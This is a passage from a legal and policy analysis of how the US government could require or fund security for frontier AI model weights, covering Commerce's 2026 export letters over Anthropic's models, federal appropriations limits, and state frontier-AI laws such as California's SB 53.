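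BIS reviews license applications under section 744.22 with a "presumption of denial." Anthropic could apply, as the letter instructed, but it had little reason to expect a license. Lutnick eventually restored access by narrowing the license requirement and then removing it.

Both grounds also require an export. Section 744.22 covers only exports, reexports and transfers of items under Commerce's control, and section 4817 has the same limit. If letting a foreigner type a question into Fable 5 isn't one of these, neither ground can support most of the letter.

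### Weights, outputs and remote use

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things that Commerce might have been trying to control.

| What Commerce controls | How well export law fits | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Well, because they are the technology itself | Foreign staff with access to the files, and anyone abroad who receives a copy |
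| Dangerous outputs, such as working attack code | Arguably, if the output is information needed to make or use a controlled item | Foreign users who obtain such outputs |
| Any remote use of the model | Badly, under Commerce's own past opinions | Every foreign user |

A control on model weights would have had the firmest legal basis, but it would not have affected ordinary users, because the weights stay on the developer's servers when people use the model over the internet. Commerce still had such a control in its regulations in June 2026, left over from the AI Diffusion Rule, but it had promised not to enforce it, and the letter relied on other provisions.

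Commerce already controls some tools for breaking into computers. If Fable 5 explained to a foreign user how to build one, the explanation might count as controlled technology. Commerce could then have required Anthropic to block such answers, which Anthropic was already trying to do. But the letter covered the models as a whole, without naming any controlled items or categories of output, so it also stopped foreign users from using Fable 5 for ordinary tasks such as translating an email.

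### Whether remote use is an export

For years, Commerce had told companies that giving customers remote access to computing power was not an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2009) advised that selling computing power over the internet is a service outside the export regulations because the provider doesn't send the customer any equipment, software or technology, so the provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality. In 2011, BIS decided that cloud companies did not need deemed-export licenses for foreign technicians who could see customers' controlled data, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2011). BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the 2009 reasoning to programs that customers run on a US server without downloading them.

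The third opinion describes almost exactly how people use Fable 5. They send data to a server, a program processes it there, and the result comes back. Commerce can find some support in the same opinion, which says "there may be export of technology in this context" even without an export of software. It can also argue that each opinion answers one company's question about particular facts, and that no one in 2014 asked about a program that could write attack code.

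A court would probably not be persuaded, because Commerce had held the opposite view on remote use for 17 years, and judges may give weight to an agency's long-held view even after *Loper Bright*.

The regulations are also hard to apply to foreigners inside the United States, who are covered only if the company "releases" technology or source code to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites BIS's 2016 statement that potential access to technology alone is not a release. A user of Fable 5 never sees its weights, design or code.

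Commerce's best reply may be to point to distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, providing them is a bit like handing over the model. The essay counters that the rule on deemed exports doesn't cover the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. Distillation also takes a very large number of questions, so it would justify limits on bulk use more readily than a ban on asking even one.

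Congress has been considering whether to give Commerce this power. On January 12, 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would add "remote access" to ECRA alongside exports. Its text, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, defines remote access as a foreign person's network access to a controlled item in another location, if the Secretary finds that the item's use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The bill was still in the Senate Banking Committee in August.

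Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that Commerce lacks the power today. That sign is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power that an agency already has. The government's position is still awkward, because 369 House members voted in January to give Commerce a power that it claimed in June to have had all along.

The bill could also give developers a legal reason to secure weights stored in the United States, though its supporters may not have intended this. It covers access "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis" and would let Commerce penalize those who provide remote access without permission. Commerce could argue that a developer provided such access if it carelessly left its weights where foreign hackers could reach them. But the wording is unclear, since "negligent" could instead describe the foreign user, and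 a court would hesitate to treat the victim of a break-in as an exporter.

ECRA already contains one power that doesn't require an export. Commerce can restrict what Americans do to support foreign military intelligence services, as a BIS rule implementing the act explains. Commerce could probably use this power to stop Anthropic from knowingly serving the GRU, but it would be much harder to use the power against a company that doesn't know one of its millions of customers is a spy.

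IEEPA, the emergency powers statute, might cover online services better than ECRA does, and US sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services. But IEEPA protects the exchange of "informational materials," which might include a model's answers. Harvard Law Review presents this protection as a limit that the export regulations lack. However, Section 4817 adopts the same limit by cross-reference, so that limit could count against the letter's first ground too.

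### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic obeyed the letter and did not sue. It had recently filed confidentially to go public, and it was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose customer of Anthropic that makes software for lawyers, did sue, filing its case in federal court in Washington on June 23, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, and they lost the model they were using to build the company's product.

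Legion argued that the letter went beyond what either ECRA or IEEPA allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also claimed that no existing export classification covered cloud access to a model. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential," arguing that a company that falls behind in AI for a few weeks may not catch up.

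Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case before a judge ruled on its central question. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said that question was whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process," according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

The steel companies beat Truman in less than eight weeks, which was very fast for a Supreme Court case. Commerce got commitments from Anthropic in less than three. A president can get a lot from a legally weak letter if the company would lose more by waiting for a ruling than by agreeing to terms. Kessler made much the same point to the House committee when he testified that companies that skip the voluntary process in Trump's June order now know that BIS can restrict their models.

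### Security as a condition of a license

The June 12 letter did not require Anthropic to isolate its weights, log access to them or look for spies among its staff. Anthropic could have complied while storing the weights on a badly protected server, as long as no foreign national used the models. The June 30 commitments are only slightly closer to a weight-security duty. The phrase "security risks" might include theft, but the dispute was about jailbreaks. By its own account, Anthropic promised early access for government testers, quick reports of jailbreaks, joint research and work on a voluntary industry standard for "security and evaluation," but it made no specific promise about guarding weights.

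Commerce could have asked for more. It often attaches conditions to licenses, and the 2009 opinion already mentions licenses that restrict who may use an exported computer, even remotely. A security condition would work like this:

1. Commerce sends a developer an is-informed letter covering its best model.
2. The developer applies for a license to serve foreign customers and employ foreign researchers.
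3. Commerce grants the license on condition that the developer keeps the weights in isolated storage, vets everyone with access and lets an outside assessor check.
4. A developer that breaks the condition violates ECRA and risks the license as well as penalties.

Such a condition would fit the military-intelligence rule well. The rule is meant to keep items from the GRU and similar services, and the GRU would gain far more from stealing the weights than from opening an account. Commerce could reasonably say it can't approve wide foreign access to a model until it knows that no one can steal the weights.

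How many companies Commerce could reach this way depends on whether remote use of a model counts as an export. If it does, every developer with foreign customers needs a license once Commerce asks for one, and few could afford to lose those customers to avoid a security condition on the license. Commerce would then have something close to a general power to make frontier developers guard their weights, even those stored in the United States. If remote use isn't an export, Commerce can mainly regulate access by foreign staff, which a developer can cut off.

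Even on the government's reading, letters are a poor way to set security standards. Each binds one company, which may not know what its competitors must do. The government can also withdraw a letter as quickly as it sent it. Anthropic could retrain a classifier within the 18 days, but isolated storage takes years to build. A company that expects the control to end within weeks will offer quick fixes and promises.

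Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish a control for all developers under 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the control list. Commerce could add a license exception for companies that meet published security standards, as the AI Diffusion Rule did. Every developer would then know which standards to meet, though the control would still apply only to exports.

The Atlantic Council wants Congress to go further and require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before the government suspends a public model. A suspension order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. These limits make sense for shutting down a product, but they would suit a duty to guard model weights less well, because the risk of theft lasts longer than a month.

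### Locking out foreign staff

Between June 12 and June 26, Anthropic's foreign employees could not use either model without a license. This part of the letter had the strongest legal basis when applied to employees who worked directly with the weights, since giving them access probably releases technology. It was also the only part that limited who could access the weights. Lutnick dropped it for Mythos 5 in the second letter, while the legally weaker ban on foreign users of Fable 5 stayed in place for another four days.

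A ban on foreign staff can improve security a little. It reduces the number of people with access, as RAND recommends, and a foreign government may find it easier to pressure an employee whose parents still live in that country. But nationality is a crude test of security risk, since it excludes a Canadian engineer with a spotless record but not an American with large gambling debts.

Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. For example, if an engineer on a work visa maintains the system that detects unusual copying, locking that engineer out makes theft easier until someone else learns the job. Over a longer period, Rozenshtein expects such controls to make it very difficult for US developers to attract foreign talent. Some of those researchers would presumably go to work for foreign competitors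 and take what they know with them.

Customers would face some of the same problems. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls based on the nationality of people who use AI. A developer that checked the passports of hundreds of millions of users could keep serving Americans after a letter like Lutnick's, but it would then have to protect a huge database of identity documents as well as its model weights.

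Commerce could instead write a license condition that limits access by job rather than nationality. The condition could let foreign researchers use the model through a narrow interface but bar nearly everyone, American or foreign, from copying the weights. This would protect the weights better than a nationality rule, and the laboratory would lose fewer researchers. But because the condition would also restrict Americans, critics could again call it a pretext.

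### A letter to the developer in Virginia

Suppose Commerce sends the same letter to the developer with no federal contract. The company keeps its weights in Virginia and has never shipped a copy abroad, but a third of its customers are foreign. Unless it can tell foreign customers from American ones, it has to shut the model down for everyone that evening or risk prosecution. It would have a strong argument in court that remote use isn't an export, but it might still settle within a month because customers who switch to a competitor may not come back.

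The letter alone would not make the company isolate its weights or vet its staff. Commerce could offer a license on those terms, and the company would probably accept if the alternative was losing a third of its revenue. But if it served only verified Americans and employed only citizens and green-card holders, it could ignore the offer and leave its servers as they were.

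## Paying for laboratory security without a new appropriation

A president can also try to improve security at AI laboratories by paying for it. Offering a company help requires no legal power over the company, but it requires money, which only Congress can provide. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had about $11 million in fiscal year 2026, while keeping a leading foreign power's spies out of one large data center could cost billions.

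### Spending only what Congress provides

Under the Constitution, money leaves the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law." Congress normally appropriates money for one fiscal year, which starts on October 1, and divides it into accounts. An agency may use each account only for the purpose Congress gave it, but may pay for anything reasonably necessary to achieve that purpose. An agency that Congress funds to defend private networks could therefore pay for test attacks on an AI laboratory, even if the appropriation doesn't mention AI.

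The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to spend more than Congress has appropriated, or to sign contracts before Congress has appropriated the money. An official who knowingly violates the Act risks up to two years in prison. Prosecutions are almost unheard of, but officials take the Act seriously because they can be fired for violating it. If a president ordered the Energy Department to build a secure data center and the department had no money for it, the department would have to wait for Congress to provide the money.

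Agencies have some room to move money. Moving it between accounts, called a transfer, requires a statute that allows it. In a typical example from U.S. Treasury's *Summary of FY 2027 Appropriations Language*, Treasury can transfer money for reviewing foreign investments to the other agencies involved after notifying Congress, but those agencies must still spend it on the reviews. Moving money within an account, called reprogramming, is easier. The Commerce Department's yearly spending laws have typically required 15 days' notice to Congress before the department reprograms money to start a new program or to increase an existing one by more than $500,000 or 10%, whichever is less.

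The Pentagon has more freedom, because Congress usually lets it transfer several billion dollars a year to meet unforeseen military needs. In 2019 President Trump used this power to move $2.5 billion toward a wall on the Mexican border, after Congress had refused most of the money he wanted. A federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that the transfer was illegal, partly because Congress had already denied the request, but the Supreme Court had let construction continue during the lawsuit. A president who moved Pentagon money into AI security would have a better case, provided Congress had not refused to fund the same thing. The hardest part would be showing that the need was unforeseen, since RAND published a report on the theft of model weights in 2024.

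In early December 2026, Congress was still negotiating appropriations for fiscal year 2027. The stopgap law was due to expire on December 11, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Stopgap laws generally continue the previous year's funding and bar new programs, so agencies could not yet count on any increase they had requested for 2027.

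### What the agencies have

Trump's June 2026 order told the Treasury Department to use existing appropriations to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The Congressional Research Service noted that Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in fiscal year 2027, which left its funding unclear. The administration had sent its budget to Congress before Trump signed the order. The White House still announced the clearinghouse's launch in July, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

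The U.S. Treasury probably has to pay for Gold Eagle, an AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse, from its general budget for salaries and expenses. It requested $59.0 million for its cybersecurity account in 2027, but that account is for the department's own systems, and a clearinghouse mostly helps protect other people's. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought the government's promises about the program were overblown, though it could help organizations decide which flaws to fix first. The program protects model weights only if one of those flaws is in a developer's own systems.

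CISA, the civilian cyberdefense agency, also has a role in the clearinghouse, but it is shrinking. The administration proposed cutting CISA's 2027 budget by $707 million, and the agency already had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk.

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ slightly. Congress's explanatory statement for 2026 gave it "up to $10,000,000," as quoted by Federal Budget IQ. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts its existing funding at $11.0 million and the request for 2027 at $28.0 million. If each employee costs $300,000 a year with overhead, $11 million pays for fewer than 40 people. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under Trump's AI Action Plan.

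The administration proposed this increase while asking Congress to cut the budget of CAISI's parent agency, NIST, from $1.85 billion to $854 million. The House version would give NIST $1.3 billion, but slightly less for its laboratory programs than the administration wanted, so CAISI's growth would have to come out of money for other research. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to authorize funding for CAISI, but an authorization does not itself provide money.

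Commerce could also move more of NIST's existing AI money to CAISI after notifying Congress. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) lists $55 million for AI at NIST in 2026, including CAISI's share. Even the full $55 million would be less than IFP's estimate. The words "up to" also suggest Congress wanted a limit.

Of these bodies, the NSA's AI Security Center probably has the most relevant skills. The NSA created it in 2023 to help secure AI for national security systems and the defense industry, according to Defense Daily's *NSA Consolidates AI Security Activities To Enhance Focus, Nakasone Says*. That mission doesn't obviously cover a developer with no defense work, but Trump's June 5 memorandum also assigns the center to help industry secure data centers and advanced AI. The center's budget isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how many laboratories it could afford to help. Congress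 sets intelligence spending levels in classified schedules, such as the one in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

### What an order could fund

| Help for a private laboratory | Where the money could come from | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Threat briefings | Salaries that the NSA, FBI and CISA already pay | Company staff need clearances to hear classified details |
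| Test attacks | Operating funds of the NSA, Cyber Command or CISA | Skilled teams are scarce, and the company has to consent |
| Staff vetting | Existing clearance budgets, for classified contract work | No general program covers other laboratory staff |
| A secure data center | Construction money at the Pentagon or Energy Department | Congress normally approves large projects individually |
| Research grants and prizes | Defense research and small-business programs | They pay for new technology, not a company's ordinary defenses |
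| Purchases under Title III of the DPA | The Defense Production Act Fund | The item must be essential to national defense, and industry unlikely to supply it in time without help |

Briefings and test attacks are the easiest to arrange, because the government can reassign people it already employs. A proposal published by IFP would have the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter, using secret software flaws, physical break-ins and employees' login details. A commercial testing firm can't imitate a foreign state that well. The proposal would also require companies to fix critical problems quickly, but without a new law an agency would generally need the company's agreement.

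A company could cover some of the cost. Under a cooperative research agreement, a federal laboratory may accept a partner's money and contribute staff and equipment, but it may not pay the partner.

Vetting 1,000 people for top-secret clearances would cost less than $10 million, at several thousand dollars per background investigation. But *Security* (Thiergart 2025), a talk by a co-leader of an industry group working toward SL5, argues that the clearance process is too slow for AI companies, which also employ many foreign researchers they can't replace. Vetting at nuclear plants costs taxpayers less because the plants pay for the FBI checks that a statute requires for people with access.

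A secure data center is the most expensive item. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that proven technology is enough to build SL5 facilities for running finished models, whereas in 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable. The proposed facilities have few outside connections and fixed software, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would be poorly suited to serving millions of customers or developing the next model. An agency could probably pay for a design study from existing research funds, but construction would normally need its own appropriation.

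Title III of the DPA lets the president install government-owned equipment in private industrial facilities to aid national defense. If a data center counts as an industrial facility, the government could put tamper-resistant hardware in a developer's server rooms, with the developer's agreement. Paying manufacturers to make more of that hardware would fit the Act better, because Title III is meant to fix shortages. Either plan would depend on how much money is left in the fund and on Congress renewing the Act again.

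The government can also offer benefits other than money. Thiergart suggests cheaper power, or exemptions from building rules, for companies that reach a high security level. President Biden tried something similar in January 2025 with an order to lease federal land for AI data centers. Developers would have had to pay for construction and follow security standards that covered model weights. Trump revoked the order that July. A later president could revive the idea, but the standards would not apply to developers that built on private land.

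### What strong protection would cost

The IFP proposal puts the cost of full-scale SL5 facilities at "tens of billions" of dollars. That figure appears to cover entire government-owned data centers, so it overstates what security alone would add. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center requires almost $40 billion in capital spending. If SL5 protection added 10%, a purely illustrative figure, it would cost about $4 billion.

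A leading state can also spend heavily on an attack. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes an attacker with a budget of up to $1 billion and about 1,000 experts. Brundage writes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear program reportedly cost about $1 billion.

Most federal cybersecurity budgets are too small to pay for this kind of protection. GovWin IQ's *Civilian Agency Cybersecurity Budgets Vary Widely in the FY 2027 Budget* (2026) gives the total requested for all civilian agencies.

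| What the money would pay for | Amount |
|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal year 2026 | $11 million |
| CAISI, requested for 2027 | $28 million |
| Treasury's cybersecurity account, requested for 2027 | $59 million |
| A top-priority attack by a leading state | Up to $1 billion |
| A 10% addition to a one-gigawatt data center | $4 billion |
| Cybersecurity at all civilian agencies, requested for 2027 | $12.2 billion |
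| Full-scale SL5 facilities | Tens of billions |

The Pentagon could afford it more easily. The administration requested $1.5 trillion for defense in 2027 (Daniels, 2026, *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*), and $4 billion is less than 0.3% of that.

The largest developers could afford it too. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so $4 billion for data center security was roughly four days' revenue. OpenAI, which was still losing money, put its annualized revenue at more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, so the same security would have cost it up to a fifth of a year's revenue.

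The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that some critical measures, such as securing hardware supply chains, would likely take years. A developer that starts such work with one year's federal money can't be sure of getting more the next year.

### Whether taxpayers should pay

Mitch and colleagues describe the argument for leaving security to the companies. Developers already want to protect their intellectual property and their reputations, and many have the money and expertise to do so without help. A subsidy might also pay a rich company for something it was going to buy anyway.

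However, a developer doesn't bear the full cost of a theft. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that companies are likely to underinvest because a breach also harms national security and other companies. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion, and better storage would cut the chance of theft by ten percentage points. The storage is worth $200 million to the developer but $2.2 billion to the country as a whole. If it costs $1 billion, a developer that considers only its own losses won't build it.

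Competition makes this worse, because a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't. The IFP proposal also points out that if a foreign government hid a backdoor in a model to use in wartime, it would not reduce the developer's profits in peacetime.

These are good reasons to expect companies to spend too little, but they don't show that taxpayers should make up the difference. A law requiring secure storage would also solve the problem, and the companies would pay. Subsidies appeal to a president mainly because there is no such law. They make more sense for smaller developers, since Mitch and colleagues warn that strict requirements could keep those developers out of the market.

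Public money is easier to justify for things companies can't buy, such as classified intelligence and realistic imitations of state attacks, and for research that would benefit every developer. For example, IAPS wants the government to fund work on AI chips that don't leak secrets through their power use or electromagnetic emissions. No single developer has much reason to pay for that research, because its competitors would benefit too.

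Brundage disagrees with the more pessimistic view that state hackers will get in anyway, or that stopping them would slow research too much to be worthwhile. Brundage finds that view reasonable but considers model weights a particularly good thing to protect.

### Help for the developer in Virginia

Suppose the developer with no federal contract asks the president for help. Using money already in its budget, the NSA could brief the company's cleared executives and, with the company's consent, send a team to attack its network. The president could not give the company $4 billion to rebuild its data center unless Congress had provided an account for such a purpose.

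If the NSA's team managed to copy the weights, the company would know what to fix but would have to pay for most of the repairs itself.

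## State security laws and the order against state AI regulation

Three states have passed laws that make large AI developers publish a plan for protecting their model weights and then follow it, whether or not they have a federal contract. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order can't cancel a state law. A year later, no federal agency appeared to have acted against the state provisions on model weights.

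### What the three laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and called it a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law requires a developer to publish a "frontier AI framework," a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover cybersecurity practices "to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer," whether "by internal or external parties," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The wording on weights also appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

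This covers tampering and theft by both employees and hackers. "Unreleased" is less clear, but it probably refers to weights the developer hasn't published, including those of models that customers can use only over the internet. A company could argue that it means models not yet on the market, but then the duty would end at launch, when the weights are still just as valuable.

The planning duty applies to companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. It would not cover a new laboratory with billions from investors but few sales. In SB 53, the California Legislature acknowledged that smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

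The laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A developer therefore can't avoid them by being based elsewhere.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the duty to publish and follow a plan | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
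| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if the incident puts people in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Only the state attorney general can seek these penalties. Developers pay for their own security and, in Illinois, for the auditor. In New York and Illinois, large developers also share the state's cost of running the program.

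### Following the company's own plan

All three laws require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its plan. A company that promises isolated storage in its plan therefore has a legal duty to isolate its weights. But none of the laws sets a minimum level of security, unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, which set one for weights stored abroad. A company could comply fully by promising only access logs and strong passwords, even if its weights were still easy to steal. Promising to stop government-backed hackers would expose it to a penalty if it fell short.

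This gives companies a reason to promise little. A company can also lower its standards later if it publishes the new plan and a justification within 30 days. New York's version leaves somewhat less room for vagueness, because the plan must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" security, while Illinois requires only a description of how the company "approaches" security.

The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to federal securities laws, which make companies disclose facts and leave the public to judge them. Disclosure works less well for securing model weights, because a company may redact anything that would endanger its cybersecurity. The redactions are sensible, since a complete plan would help attackers, but they prevent the public from judging the redacted parts.

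The FTC can act against deceptive claims about security, but a developer can avoid making any by publishing nothing. The state laws fill this gap by requiring large developers to publish a security plan, and the state can penalize them for false statements about whether they are following it.

California and New York have no clear way yet to check whether a company follows its plan, according to Akerman. Illinois will require independent audits. The other two laws have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The company can't hire an auditor with a financial interest in it. Auditors can read the unredacted documents but may have to read them at the company's offices without taking notes. They will still measure the company mainly against its own plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass.

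The penalties are also small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and most frontier developers are much larger. Strong protection for a big data center might cost thousands of times more. Bad publicity and the risk of repeated violations probably matter more to these companies than the first penalty.

### Thefts that companies don't have to report

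A foreign intelligence service could copy a model's weights without triggering the duty to report. The laws count "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of SB 53 describes the same definition. Stealing a model to study it or to save on research normally injures no one, at least at first.

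The other kinds of incident don't fill this gap. One is harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, but that harm might come years after the theft, if ever. CISA's pending rule on cyber incidents would probably require a report of the theft itself.

The legislatures worried mainly about what a model might do, and about theft as one way a developer could lose control of a dangerous model. The definition reflects that concern, but under it state officials may not hear about a theft in time to investigate it. Requiring companies to report any confirmed theft of frontier weights would be a simple improvement.

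### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026, no attorney general appeared to have brought a public case under SB 53. New York and Illinois couldn't yet bring cases under their laws.

States have used older laws against AI developers. *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes separate but coordinated lawsuits that attorneys general from eight states filed against OpenAI on October 14. The attorneys general alleged that OpenAI violated laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices by marketing ChatGPT as safe. A state could use the same kind of law against a developer that lied to customers about how it stored its weights, even if the developer was too small for SB 53 to cover.

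### Why an order can't cancel a state law

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, after Congress had declined twice that year to override state AI laws. In July, the Senate almost unanimously rejected a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them, and lawmakers then left similar language out of the annual defense bill, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026).

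Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. An agency's rule can also override state law if Congress gave the agency power to make it. A president's instruction to federal officials is none of these, so ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) advised companies that state AI laws remained enforceable unless a court or Congress acted.

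The Supreme Court rejected a more direct attempt in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had signed a memorandum telling state courts to review the cases of certain Mexican prisoners, as an international court had ordered. Texas refused, and the justices held that the memorandum did not bind the state because neither Congress nor a treaty had given Bush that power.

Presidents have had more success with foreign agreements. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it interfered with agreements the president had made with Germany and other countries. If a president agreed with an ally on how to protect model weights, the government could cite that case against a conflicting state law, but Order 14365 doesn't rest on any foreign agreement.

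### What the order told agencies to do

Without legislation to override state laws, the order relies on indirect methods, as Goodwin's *Trump's AI Preemption Executive Order* (2025) explains.

The Justice Department had 30 days to form an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states over AI laws it considers unconstitutional, preempted or otherwise unlawful. The task force can ask a judge to block a law but can't suspend one itself. (A different Justice Department group, which Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, describes, coordinates enforcement against people and companies that misuse AI.)

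Someone suing to block SB 53 would probably argue that it unduly burdens interstate commerce or violates free speech. The commerce argument has been weaker since 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's pork rules even though most of the affected farms were in other states. The speech argument could threaten the duty to publish a plan, since the government generally needs a good reason to make a company speak. It would be much weaker against a duty to secure model weights, because that duty regulates conduct rather than speech.

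The Commerce Department missed its March 11, 2026 deadline to list "onerous" state laws, and no list appeared to have come out by early December. The list would have no legal effect on state laws, but the task force could use it to choose which ones to challenge.

The order also called for withholding some federal broadband money from states with onerous AI laws. The government's $42.45 billion broadband program has about $21 billion left after paying for planned networks. POTs and PANs' *New BEAD*, from a telecommunications blog, quotes the instruction that these states "are ineligible for non-deployment funds," meaning money for purposes other than building networks. The agency in charge delayed its guidance in March, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In September it decided to spend some of the money on homes and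 businesses that still lacked service. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) reports that guidance on other uses would wait until the agency knew more about the cost, and that the whole process could take about nine months.

A state might weaken its AI law to keep its share of the grant money. It could also sue, because presidents generally can't add conditions to grants without permission from Congress. In 2018, the appeals court in San Francisco held an order on grants to cities unlawful mainly for that reason.

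Finally, Trump gave assignments to two independent agencies:

- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. This could threaten SB 53 more than anything else in the order, because SB 53 is largely about reporting and disclosure. But the FCC's statute covers communications by wire and radio, and a court would want to know where Congress mentioned AI developers. The FCC's deadline also depends on when Commerce issues its list.
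- The FTC had to explain when its law against deception overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs." The FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement in July by a 2–0 vote. It argued that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme."

The FTC's statement is guidance rather than a rule, as Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* points out, so a judge wouldn't have to follow it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the FTC that the agency can't preempt state laws that Congress hasn't displaced (EFF, 2026). The EFF is probably right about SB 53, since securing a model's weights doesn't change its answers.

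### The Colorado and Minnesota cases

Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. The order singled out no other state law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). xAI sued Colorado on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on April 24. Joining the case was the administration's first court action against a state AI law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*.

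The department's complaint was about equal protection, not Trump's order. It argued that the law pushed companies to consider race and other characteristics to even out results. The judge let the department join the case because a civil rights statute gives it a right to join important equal protection cases, according to the docket reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The department couldn't use that right in a dispute only about computer security.

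On April 27 the court paused enforcement, with Colorado's agreement, until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. Colorado repealed and replaced the law on May 14, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The pause also covers the replacement. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that xAI's request isn't due until the state finishes its rules, and that the state had scheduled a hearing on them for October 26. By mid-November the judge had not ruled on whether either law was constitutional.

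The department also supported xAI against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4 the judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). xAI appealed. Neither case has tested how far federal policy can displace a state AI law.

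### Whether the security provisions are a target

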